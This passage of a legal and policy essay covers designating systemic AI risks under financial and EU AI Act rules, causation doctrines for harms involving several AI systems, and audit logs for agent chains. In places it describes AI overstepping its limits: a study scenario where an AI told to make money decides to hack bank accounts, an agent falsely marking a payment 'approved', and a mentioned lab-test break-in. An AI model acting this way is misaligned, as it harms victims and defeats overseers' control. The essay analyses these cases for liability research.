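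The practical difference may be small, however, because the council hasn't designated any company since MetLife, under any version of the guidance. The council's committee on designations was supposed to meet every quarter. The inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators reported in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that it didn't meet between December 2019 and July 2024. The council explained that no company had been selected for the committee to discuss.

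### Firms or activities?

The choice between designating firms and regulating activities matters a great deal for interaction harm. Suppose 40 investment managers each control $50 billion and run trading agents built on the same AI model. Any one of them could collapse without much effect on the others. But if prices dip and all 40 managers' agents start selling, they are selling from combined holdings of $2 trillion. A council that examines the managers one at a time will find each too small to designate. A rule for everyone who uses trading agents, such as a limit on how fast they may sell into a falling market, would address the problem directly. It would also have covered the selling program in the Flash Crash, regardless of who owned it.

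Finance had this problem long before AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* cites the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which more than 1,000 smaller institutions failed. They got into trouble by doing similar things at the same time, and a list of the largest firms would have missed most of them.

Bipartisan Policy Center's *Regulate Non-Banks by Focusing on Products and Activities* argues that designating individual firms is also slow, treats every designated company as equally risky, and pushes risky business toward firms that aren't designated. The last point matters for AI regulation because a customer can switch to another company's model much faster than an insurer can move its policies.

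Yet a regulator who looks only at activities may not see how they combine inside one company. AIG insured other firms against default and lent out securities, and it failed because of losses in both businesses, which turned out to be linked. Supervisors who examine a whole firm are more likely to notice such links. The same is true for a company whose AI agents write code, run its servers and hold its passwords, where each activity might look safe by itself.

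The bigger weakness of the activities approach in the United States is that the council can only recommend rules to agencies, which may lack the power or the will to adopt them. After the 2019 change, the Congressional Research Service found that the council had formally recommended such rules only once, in 2012, for money market funds. The law professor Jeremy Kress (2019) told the Senate that relying mainly on activities would fail because American financial regulation is "riddled with gaps." *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) treats the two approaches as complements, which seems right. For the 40 investment managers, using both would mean a selling limit for all of them and close supervision of any firm whose own collapse would spread. The council's proposal also allows both, but it leaves activity rules to other agencies and makes supervision of individual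 firms a last resort.

### Naming the shared supplier

Another way to deal with the 40 managers is to supervise the company that supplies them all. Britain and the European Union already do this for technology that banks and insurers depend on. Britain calls the suppliers critical third parties. The EU's rules are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

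| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury | Three EU financial authorities jointly |
| Test | Failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system | A large-scale failure would have systemic effects, given how many financial firms use the supplier, how important they are, how far their critical work depends on it, and how hard it is to replace |
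| Duties | Follow six basic rules, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators; manage risks, test for severe disruption and report incidents | Give information, admit inspectors, and say within 60 days whether it will follow the overseer's recommendations |
| Powers | Demand information, give binding directions, criticize the supplier publicly, restrict or ban its services to financial firms | Inspect and recommend; impose daily penalties for refusing to cooperate; as a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using the supplier |

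Britain made its first designations in July 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names companies from the Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators began overseeing them on July 13, and the government expects to name more. EU authorities had designated 19 suppliers the previous November, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The EU list includes the large cloud companies as well as Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, the telephone company Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

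The British regulators can't fine a supplier. The EU penalty can reach 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate, for up to six months. A supplier with a turnover of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, could therefore owe €2 million a day, or about €365 million over six months. But the penalty is for withholding information or blocking an inspection, so a supplier that cooperates fully and then rejects a recommendation doesn't owe it. The main pressure on such a supplier is that the authorities can order its customers to leave, although if the supplier is hard to replace, that order might cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

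No company on the British list was designated mainly as an AI developer. Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) connects the announcement with a report on AI in finance that the House of Commons Treasury Committee published earlier that year. The committee had urged the government to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies. Banks often rent models through the designated clouds, so some AI may already be covered, but a bank that buys directly from the developer doesn't get that protection.

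Adding AI developers to the list would help, but these regimes are aimed at interruptions, such as a data center outage that every customer of a cloud company notices within minutes. A popular model could underestimate the same kind of credit risk at 50 banks without interrupting the service or triggering an alert at the banks, and regulators would receive no incident report. The British test covers "failure" as well as disruption, so a regulator could argue that a model giving everyone the same wrong answer has failed. But the duties are mostly about keeping services running and restoring them. A regulator worried about shared errors would want to give the same test cases to several banks' models and compare the mistakes, which outage rehearsals don't do.

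### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, whether or not they are used in finance. Such a model has "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk is of effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread widely as other companies build on the model.

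Since advanced ability is hard to define, the act adds a presumption. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers usually estimate the number like this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

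6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is 3.6 times the threshold. With the same amount of text, any model above about 111 billion parameters would cross it. Later training counts too, including fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the line by calling the last part of training something else.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A company plans its computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training has finished. With the notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. For the 400-billion-parameter model, it might present test results showing that newer models are far more capable. Evidence that the model hasn't hurt anyone would help little. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its status.

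The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the computing used;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- its results on tests of ability, including how well it learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use;
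- its reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- its number of registered end users.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but it must give new and detailed reasons. It can also challenge the designation in the EU's courts. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

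Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at the EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

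The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It doesn't need such a finding to designate a model as having systemic risk or to order changes, so a company could be subject to every duty in Article 55 without anyone having criticized its conduct.

### One provider at a time

Article 55 makes each provider responsible for its own model, so it is poorly suited to harms that occur even though every model behaves acceptably alone. If nine providers had each supplied one of the nine identically instructed agents in the experiment, all nine could have honestly reported that they found nothing wrong.

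The act's preamble mentions the effects of "interaction and tool use" among the possible risks, and a provider has to consider how others will use its model. These provisions may require a provider to test many copies of its own model together, but they probably couldn't make it test a competitor's unreleased model. The Commission is better placed to test different companies' models together, because it receives reports from all the providers and has the power to evaluate models itself. It could run several companies' agents in one simulated market or clinic and observe how they affect one another. The act doesn't clearly require such tests, and the Commission would need a lot of computing power and expertise to run them.

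A second gap is that the act often does not cover models that never leave the laboratory. It mainly covers models that a provider makes available in the EU. Once a provider does so, it must also consider risks from the model's development. Harm can also begin with a model that has not been released, as the break-in at Hugging Face did during a laboratory test.

### Do the thresholds age?

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, and becomes less reliable over time. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that performed close to the leading models of the day, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. If better methods cut the computing needed for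 a given ability to a third every year, an ability that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would take 4 × 10²⁴ two years later, and the presumption would no longer apply to new models trained that way. Older models above the threshold would keep their status unless their providers successfully argued for an exception.

The usual defense of the threshold is that it is only a first filter, since the Commission can change it without new legislation and can designate a smaller model using the criteria in Annex XIII. MetLife's case suggests a better defense, which is that a crude rule that works on the first day is probably worth more than a careful finding about a model that nobody uses anymore. The council spent 17 months, from the first notice to the final vote, building a case against one insurer, and lost. An AI developer may replace its best model more than once in that time. A presumption based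 on a number that the developer already knows avoids most of that delay, because the developer has to show why the duties shouldn't apply.

The defense is weaker for small models used in large numbers. Ten thousand agents running on a small model could exhaust a shared resource or crash a market even if no single agent is especially capable. The Commission could cite the model's reach as grounds for designating it, but reach is meant to help identify models whose abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A hiring tool like the one in the study of 156 employers is too specialized to count as a general-purpose model, although the act has separate rules for AI used in employment.

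### No money for the injured

None of these designations entitles anyone to compensation. If a designated cloud company fails and a small business can't pay its staff for a week, regulators can order the cloud company to improve its backups, but the business has to seek a remedy under its contract or ordinary liability law. Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets.

Defenders would answer that designation is supposed to prevent the loss, and that prevention may be the only useful remedy for a harm large enough to bankrupt the company responsible. Designation can also help a later claimant indirectly. EU law presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, so someone injured by an AI medical assistant could invoke that presumption by arguing that the developer of the underlying model skipped a test required by Article 55. A court would have to decide whether a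 duty aimed at risks to society as a whole was also meant to protect an individual patient, and whether the defective product was the model or only the finished assistant. If the developer did everything Article 55 requires, the patient can't use this presumption, however serious the injury.

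## Proving causation when many systems contributed

An injured person who can't rely on a legal presumption has to prove what caused her injury. When several AI systems were involved, the but-for test may produce an absurd result even if everyone knows what each system did. More often, nobody knows which system caused the injury. Courts faced both problems long before AI, in cases about hunters, asbestos and a pregnancy drug.

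### When either system would have been enough

Suppose a hospital's booking server crashes if it receives more than 1,000 requests a second. An insurer's AI agent and a pharmacy chain's AI agent malfunction, and at the same moment each starts sending 1,500 requests a second. The server crashes and patients miss their appointments. Either agent alone would have crashed the server, so neither is a but-for cause. A court that applied the but-for test strictly would have to conclude that neither company caused the crash.

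The NESS test avoids this result. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea, and the law professor Richard Wright refined it in 1985. The name stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set." An event is a cause if it was needed to complete some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. For the insurer, the test works like this:

1. List the conditions that existed: the server's limit of 1,000 requests, the lack of a filter to block excess traffic, the insurer's requests and the pharmacy's requests.
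2. Choose a set that was enough to crash the server, such as the limit, the missing filter and the insurer's requests.
3. Take the insurer's requests out of that set. What remains is not enough, so the insurer's agent was a cause.

The same steps make the pharmacy's agent a cause. The test also works when no agent could have done the damage alone. Suppose three companies' agents each send 600 requests a second, and any two of them can crash the server but one cannot. Removing any one leaves 1,200 requests a second, which is still enough to crash the server, so none is a but-for cause. But each agent is a necessary part of a pair that is enough, so all three are causes.

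A drawback of the NESS test is that it counts tiny contributions as causes. A fourth agent that sends five requests a second is also a cause, because adding its five to 996 of the others' requests would complete a sufficient set. The Third Restatement excuses trivial contributions.

The hospital would need its server's logs showing how many requests each agent sent and when. If the insurer's agent crashed the server at 2:00 and the pharmacy's requests began at 2:01, the pharmacy's agent did not cause the crash. The test determines only whether an agent caused the harm, so dividing the loss requires some other measure of each agent's contribution.

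Conduct can be a but-for cause of harm without being wrongful. When five employers all reject the same applicant, each rejection is a but-for cause of her being rejected everywhere, but she has no claim if they all behaved lawfully.

### When only one of them did it

The classic case on unidentified wrongdoers is the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men when a bird flew up between them. Both men fired toward him from 75 yards away, and one pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but because they had used the same kind of gun and shot, Summers couldn't prove whose pellet it was. The court required each man to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss. The court reasoned that defendants usually have better evidence than the victim, and that otherwise both men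 could escape liability by blaming each other.

In an AI version, two contractors' agents share one account on a client's database, and one of them deletes the data, but the database log records only the account. The client would have to prove that both contractors had been careless, for example by letting agents delete data without approval, and that one of the two agents did it. Each contractor's own logs should show what its agent did, so a contractor with good records could clear itself. One without records might have to pay for everything, so contractors have a strong reason to keep them. The rule doesn't apply if a stranger could have stolen the password, because then the culprit may not be among the defendants.

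With two hunters, the chance that either one fired the pellet is 50%, just short of what a claimant must normally prove. With three, it falls to a third, and each could argue that he probably didn't do it. The Second Restatement nevertheless applies the rule to "two or more actors." Geistfeld explains this in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* by treating the defendants as a group. The claimant proves that the group caused the harm, and a member can't escape liability just because another member might have done it. By that reasoning, the group could include ten companies, as long as each of them was careless.

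English law relaxes the test in another way. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Doctors had no way to tell whose asbestos had started the disease. The House of Lords held each employer liable because each had materially increased the risk. In 2006 the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but within months Parliament restored liability for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases.

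Suppose three health companies' agents each carelessly post a copy of a woman's medical records online, and a blackmailer uses one of them. Download logs could show how much each copy added to the risk, even if nobody can trace the blackmailer's copy. But English judges have mostly kept *Fairchild* to asbestos cancers, and have said that the possible causes must work in the same way. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby's blindness had five possible causes, only one of which was the hospital's mistake with oxygen, and the Lords refused to relax the usual test for causation. A judge might also be unwilling to extend *Fairchild* to companies that failed to keep logs, because the workers in that case faced a limit of science, and courts usually handle missing logs through rules on evidence.

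American courts often relax the test without announcing a special rule. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that some acts are wrongful because they make a certain kind of accident more likely. If that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. This leniency could help the parents of an already mentally ill child who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, if they can show that the developer plainly neglected safety. It helps much less when someone is harmed by an interaction between systems and every company took reasonable care.

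### Market shares and products that differ

Between 1947 and 1971, millions of pregnant American women took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed rare cancers a generation later. Hundreds of companies had made the drug, and by then few of the women could find out whose pills they had taken. Applying *Summers* to hundreds of companies and making each pay the whole loss would have been very harsh. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California instead let a daughter sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. The court later confirmed that each maker owes only its own share, so a company with 10% of sales pays 10% of the damages. Over many cases, each company should pay for about as much harm as it caused.

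Other states are split on whether to adopt the rule, and courts that accept it usually require the products to be "fungible." In *Beyond Market Share Liability*, Rostron finds that judges have used the word in three senses: products that people can substitute for each other, products that look alike, and products that carry the same risk. He argues that only the last sense matters. DES pills came in different colors and shapes, but every milligram was equally dangerous, so sales were a good measure of the harm each company had done.

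Courts apply the requirement inconsistently. One court accepted a claim over a gasoline additive because each unit of the additive was equally harmful, even though it made up from 2% to 15% of the fuel, depending on the company. Another rejected a claim over benzene in gasoline because the benzene content varied from zero to 5%.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models resemble one another, and some injuries may not appear for years. She adds that the rule would encourage companies to keep track of their products. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but that doesn't mean they cause harm equally often, as *Sindell* requires. The rule would best fit a case where ten companies host the same open-weight model unchanged, with the same instructions and safeguards.

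Usage shares would also have to cover the kind of use and the period involved in the harm. A company's share of all chatbot conversations is a poor guide to its share of questions about insulin doses in a particular month. Hosting companies could use their logs to estimate how many such questions their models received, with some loss of privacy for users, but nobody has a complete count for models that people run on their own computers.

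Rostron would drop the requirement of equal risk and adjust the shares instead. Suppose a man received a dangerous insulin dose from one of three companies' chatbots, and no longer knows which. All three companies were careless, and his loss is $100,000. Multiplying each company's usage share by its rate of dangerous answers, then dividing by the total for all three, gives its share of the risk:

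| Company | Share of dosing questions | Dangerous answers per million | Owes by usage alone | Owes after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 | $60,000 | $25,500 |
| B | 30% | 5 | $30,000 | $31,900 |
| C | 10% | 20 | $10,000 | $42,600 |

The smallest company owes the most, because its chatbot is ten times as dangerous as the market leader's.

An expert could estimate each model's error rate by asking them all the same questions, if the companies had kept the versions they were running at the time. Rostron also suggests using traceable injuries to divide responsibility for untraceable ones, as courts might do with guns that the police have recovered. This would be misleading for AI because downloaded models often leave no logs, so the traceable cases would overstate hosted services' share of the harm.

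He accepts that the claimant must still prove that every defendant was careless or sold a defective product, and that the method doesn't work for a fault that only one maker's product had, or for exposure to hundreds of different products. It also fails when nobody knows roughly when the exposure happened, which defeated a claim over lead paint whose layers dated from anywhere between 1933 and 1969. With AI, dated chats would often help establish the timing. A more serious obstacle for AI is that an insulin overdose looks the same whether it came from a chatbot, a nurse or a typing mistake, whereas DES left a distinctive injury.

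Both methods divide responsibility for an injury that one unknown product caused. In the example of three agents that each sent 600 requests a second, everyone knows who contributed, and the remaining problem is who pays.

### Who pays, and how people assign blame

Suppose the hospital lost $9 million and one of the three companies is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the hospital still gets $9 million, and the two solvent companies divide the missing third. If each company owed only its own share, the hospital would get $6 million. Under the joint rule, the hospital also needs to identify only one solvent company that is legally responsible. The companies can then use their logs to argue about shares, so the burden of producing detailed evidence falls on those most likely to have it.

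The rule can be hard on a rich company that contributed very little, and many American states have limited it for that reason. Lior would also apply the rule when several companies control one agent, such as a developer that shapes the agent's behavior and an operator that supervises it.

When juries divide fault, they may not reason in the way the legal tests assume. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money and the system decides to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. When the user instead told the system to do the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. Yet participants thought the theft was about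 as unlikely without the AI as without the user, so they were judging causation by more than the but-for test.

People also rated humans as more causal than machines for the same act. A human who hacked accounts on an AI's instructions got a causal rating of 84, while an AI that did so on a human's instructions got 62. When the researchers added a developer that had skipped safety tests, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. The user's rating fell, but the AI's barely changed.

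The last experiment matters most for lawsuits over chains of agents. The researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user still gave the same innocent instruction to make money, but participants' causal rating of the user fell from 51 to 25. A defense lawyer could exploit this by describing a client's system as many separate parts. Participants answered alone, without a judge's instructions or other jurors to argue with, so the effect might be smaller in a real trial.

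### When the evidence is statistical

Sometimes the evidence shows clearly that a system hurt people but not which people. Suppose a group of hospitals would ordinarily miss 1,000 strokes a year. They adopt an AI tool that decides which patients to scan first, and the number rises to 1,600. The relative risk is the rate with the tool divided by the rate without it, here 1.6. If the patients were otherwise similar and the tool only added missed strokes, the probability that it caused a given one is:

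(relative risk − 1) / relative risk = 0.6 / 1.6 = 37.5%

A patient has to show a probability above 50% that the tool caused their missed stroke, which requires a relative risk above 2. The tool caused 600 of the 1,600 missed strokes, so the probability for each patient is 37.5% and all 1,600 claims fail.

Under proportional recovery, each patient would receive 37.5% of her loss. The table compares the two approaches when each missed stroke costs $100,000, and adds a worse tool that raises the number to 2,500:

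| | 1,000 rises to 1,600 | 1,000 rises to 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the tool caused a given case | 37.5% | 60% |
| Harm the tool caused | $60 million | $150 million |
| Damages under all-or-nothing recovery | $0 | $250 million |
| Damages under proportional recovery | $60 million | $150 million |

All-or-nothing recovery charges the developer too little in one case and too much in the other. Proportional recovery charges the right total, but some of the money goes to patients the tool didn't harm, so those it did harm get too little. With the first tool, all 1,600 patients get $37,500 each, although it harmed only 600 of them. According to Rostron, some courts allow partial recovery when a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a less-than-even chance of survival, but courts haven't extended the idea to mass exposure.

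English law makes an exception for mesothelioma. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a factory's asbestos had raised an office worker's risk by only 18%, which implies about a 15% chance that it caused her disease. The Supreme Court applied the exception, which comes from *Fairchild*, and the employer was liable for the whole loss.

Proportional recovery also depends heavily on the baseline. If the hospitals would really have missed 1,200 strokes without the tool, it caused only 400, and the probability that it caused any given miss drops to 25%. Courts check whether chance could explain gaps in selection rates, but doing the same for the increase in missed strokes won't reveal an error in the baseline.

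Logs could change the result. Suppose they show that the tool gave a low priority to 800 of the 1,600 patients, and that all 600 extra missed strokes were among them. The probability that the tool caused the missed stroke is then 600/800, or 75%, for each of those 800 patients, so their claims succeed even under the ordinary rule. The totals can also hide harm. If the tool prevented 300 missed strokes and caused 900 new ones, the total still rises from 1,000 to 1,600, but the tool caused 900 of those 1,600 cases, or 56%.

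### Suing as a group

Proving a relative risk takes expensive experts. If the evidence against the stroke tool cost $200,000, it wouldn't be worth collecting for one patient's $100,000 claim, but 1,600 patients could split the cost for $125 each. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. To get damages in an American federal court, they must usually show that the questions common to all the claims outweigh those specific to each person.

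Shared algorithms make it easier to prove that many people's harms had a common cause. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused the retailer of discrimination in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court rejected the class, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. If one program had made them, an expert could have tested it once for everyone. Companies reply that their software only makes recommendations, as landlords using RealPage said about their rents. A court then has to examine how often people decided for themselves.

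Personalized output makes group claims harder. A bank's customers all saw the same text on its old web page, but each has a different conversation with its chatbot. Language models' output is also partly random, so two customers in the same position can get different advice. If customers claim that the bank misled them, a judge may have to examine thousands of conversations separately.

Legislators can make causation easier to prove by placing liability further up the supply chain, because the question of whether a developer tested its model properly has the same answer for every user. In copyright cases against AI companies, a company copies millions of works in the same way when it trains a model, but a court may have to consider separately whether a particular output copies a particular work. The drawback is that a developer may be held liable for things its customers did.

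The law can also remove the need to prove individual causation. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that the pharmacy chain's AI-scored video interview was a lie detector test, which Massachusetts prohibits employers from using. If he was right, every applicant who took the interview had the same claim, whether or not the score affected the hiring decision. Illinois similarly lets people sue companies that collect their face scans or fingerprints without consent. Such laws are easy to enforce, but they can impose very large damages for practices that did little harm, and federal courts still require claimants to show a concrete injury.

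Joining a class doesn't lower the standard of proof. The Supreme Court accepted statistical evidence from a group of workers in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) because each worker could have used it in a separate suit. The 1,600 stroke patients, each with a 37.5% chance of being right about the cause, would therefore still lose as a class unless the law allowed proportional recovery.

If courts allowed recovery without proof of which customers were harmed, a class action would be the natural way to distribute the money. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends an overpriced account to 6,000 customers, and an honest chatbot would have recommended it to 4,500. The extra 1,500 customers lost $400 each, for a total of $600,000. Rerunning the conversations on an honest chatbot wouldn't reliably identify them, because its advice can change from one run to the next, and two equally honest chatbots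 may give the same person different advice. A court could instead order the bank to pay $600,000 and give each of the 6,000 customers $100.

### What climate cases add

Climate change is the nearest precedent for a harm with very many contributors. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE. A glacial lake above his city, Huaraz, was growing as the ice melted, and he feared it would flood his house. He estimated that RWE had produced 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, and asked it to pay that share of the cost of flood protection, about €17,000.

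RWE's emissions failed the ordinary but-for test because the glacier would have melted without them. On May 28, 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm nevertheless accepted that a large emitter can in principle have to pay for protection, even on another continent, in proportion to its emissions. The claimant, Lliuya, lost because the court found the danger to his house too small. Its expert had put the chance of floodwater reaching the house within 30 years at about 1%. The reasoning is encouraging for people harmed by many AI systems together, but it came from one German court, in a case the claimant lost, under a property law that protects owners from interference.

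Vermont and New York passed climate superfund laws in May and December 2024, respectively, that charge large fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. Neither state has to prove that a company was careless or that its emissions caused a particular flood. Both laws apply to companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions over a set period. New York plans to collect $75 billion over 25 years, or $3 billion a year, so a company with 5% of the covered emissions would owe $150 million a year. The federal government sued both states in May 2025, arguing that federal law overrides the statutes.

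A legislature could charge AI companies in a similar way, but it would have trouble choosing what to count. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and researchers can estimate emissions from decades of records of coal, oil and gas production. AI has no equivalent unit. Computing power measures the size of an activity rather than its danger, so a billion harmless translations may use more of it than one disastrous trade.

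Interaction harms also don't grow steadily with each contribution. The booking server can handle 1,000 requests a second and crashes if it gets one more. If three agents send 600 each, splitting the loss equally is a fair way to allocate it, but doesn't measure what each agent did. If one agent sends 900 and two others send 100 each, dividing by volume assigns 82% of the loss to the first, even though the server would have stayed up if any one of the three had sent nothing.

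## Records that trace harm through a chain of AI agents

Every test for causation and every method of dividing a loss depends on knowing what each system did. When AI agents from different companies pass work to one another, often nobody has all of that information.

### One payment, three companies

Suppose the owner of a bakery tells her bookkeeping agent to pay a flour supplier's invoice for $780. The agent, which company A sells, passes the job to company B's invoice agent. That agent misreads the amount as $7,800 and asks company C's payment agent to send it. The supplier goes bankrupt the next day, and the extra $7,020 is gone. A court would want to see this:

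| Who acted | Instruction received | Output | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's bookkeeping agent | "Pay the flour invoice" | "Process and pay this invoice" | May pay up to $1,000 without asking the owner |
| Company B's invoice agent | "Process and pay this invoice" | "Pay $7,800, approved" | No limit stated |
| Company C's payment agent | "Pay $7,800, approved" | $7,800 sent to the supplier | May pay any approved invoice |

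Company C's log, read alone, shows an approved invoice and an accurate payment. The full table shows three mistakes. A's agent left out the spending limit, B's agent misread the amount and called it approved when nobody had approved it, and C's agent didn't check where the approval came from. Correcting any one of them would probably have prevented the loss.

### Proposals for mandatory records

Anita Srinivasan argued in June 2026, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, that current liability rules assume a single agent with a known developer. In a chain, a company may not even know which agents worked on its behalf. She wants lawmakers to do three things:

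- require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it;
- give every agent a verifiable identity that connects it to a developer;
- decide how companies share liability when their agents combined without a human choosing the combination.

Srinivasan suggests dividing liability through joint and several liability, shares based on fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption would make company A the main defendant in the bakery case. That seems a sensible starting point, since A is the only company the owner dealt with and its agent brought in B's. But her list of what to record leaves out what each agent was authorized to do. A log of instructions and outputs would show that A's agent mentioned no limit, but not that a limit existed.

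In January 2026, Singapore launched the first government framework specifically for AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative the next month, with agent identity as a core research priority. A NIST concept paper describes how existing identity standards could work for agents. As of June, according to Srinivasan, there was still no legal duty to use existing tracing technology. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, had published a common format for recording agents' actions. The protocols that connect agents were less useful for tracing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has no audit function and that Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol provides only an identifier for linking related messages.

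### How much did each act matter?

Given a good enough record, a computer can calculate how much each act mattered. The usual measure is the degree of responsibility, which the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined in 2004:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this act. If the outcome already depends on the act, k is 0 and the degree is 1. If no set of changes would make the outcome depend on the act, the degree is 0.

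Suppose two agents each order a warehouse robot into an aisle where someone is working, and either order is enough to cause the injury. Canceling only one order wouldn't prevent the injury, so neither order is a cause under the but-for test. But removing one order would make the other decisive. Because that takes one change, k is 1 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Both orders are also causes under the NESS test, but it doesn't include degrees.

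Suppose eleven agents vote 11–0 to release a contaminated batch of medicine, and six votes are enough. An agent's vote becomes decisive only if five others switch, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each agent's degree is 1/6.

These degrees of responsibility can't be used directly as shares of damages, because they don't always add up to 1. If the contaminated medicine causes $6 million of harm and each of the eleven agents' owners pays one-sixth, the victims collect $11 million. After a 6–5 vote, each of the six agents in the majority would have a degree of 1, and the victims would collect $36 million. The two halves in the warehouse case add up to 1 only by coincidence. A court could scale the degrees to add up to 1, but in both votes that would split the loss equally. The degree also ignores fault, since an agent that checked the batch carefully gets the same number as one that didn't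 look. Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments.

### Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, built an audit system around this calculation. Each message between agents carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect it is supposed to have. The system seals the messages in batches. Each seal is a short code calculated from every message in the batch and from the previous seal, so altering or deleting an old message leaves a visible mismatch. After an accident, the system works backward from the harm:

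1. It discards any command whose effect never reached the harm.
2. It calculates the degree of responsibility for the rest, including failures to act, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt.
3. It replays the incident with each supposed cause removed, and drops the cause if the harm doesn't become less likely.
4. It checks whether each agent broke a duty that its operator had registered.

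Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of agents solving school math problems, with some faults planted deliberately. They measured error as the total gap between the reported degrees of responsibility and the correct ones. The average error was 0.159 for Audita, 0.223 for the best competing method, and 0.589 for a language model that only read the log. The competing method did better than Audita when the agents ran on the smallest of the three models tested. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver that made a mistake shared responsibility with the agent that combined the answers and should have caught it. A method that can identify only one agent would have missed at least one responsible agent in each of those cases.

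Audita made no errors on simulated robot accidents based on public accident reports, but the correct answers came from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. The perfect score shows that the software calculates the degree of responsibility correctly, but not that the degree is fair. The 300 simulated accidents with no culprit are better evidence, because Audita named no culprit in any of them, while language models named one every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer.

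When Du and Chen kept the facts constant and changed only the registered duties, findings of culpability flipped in about 70% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore strongly influences the verdict, and Audita can't determine what those duties should be.

Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- An auditor can rerun the agents exactly. A company that runs its own model with fixed settings can arrange this, but with a model hosted by another company the replay usually gives only a statistical estimate.
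- All influence between agents passes through the record.
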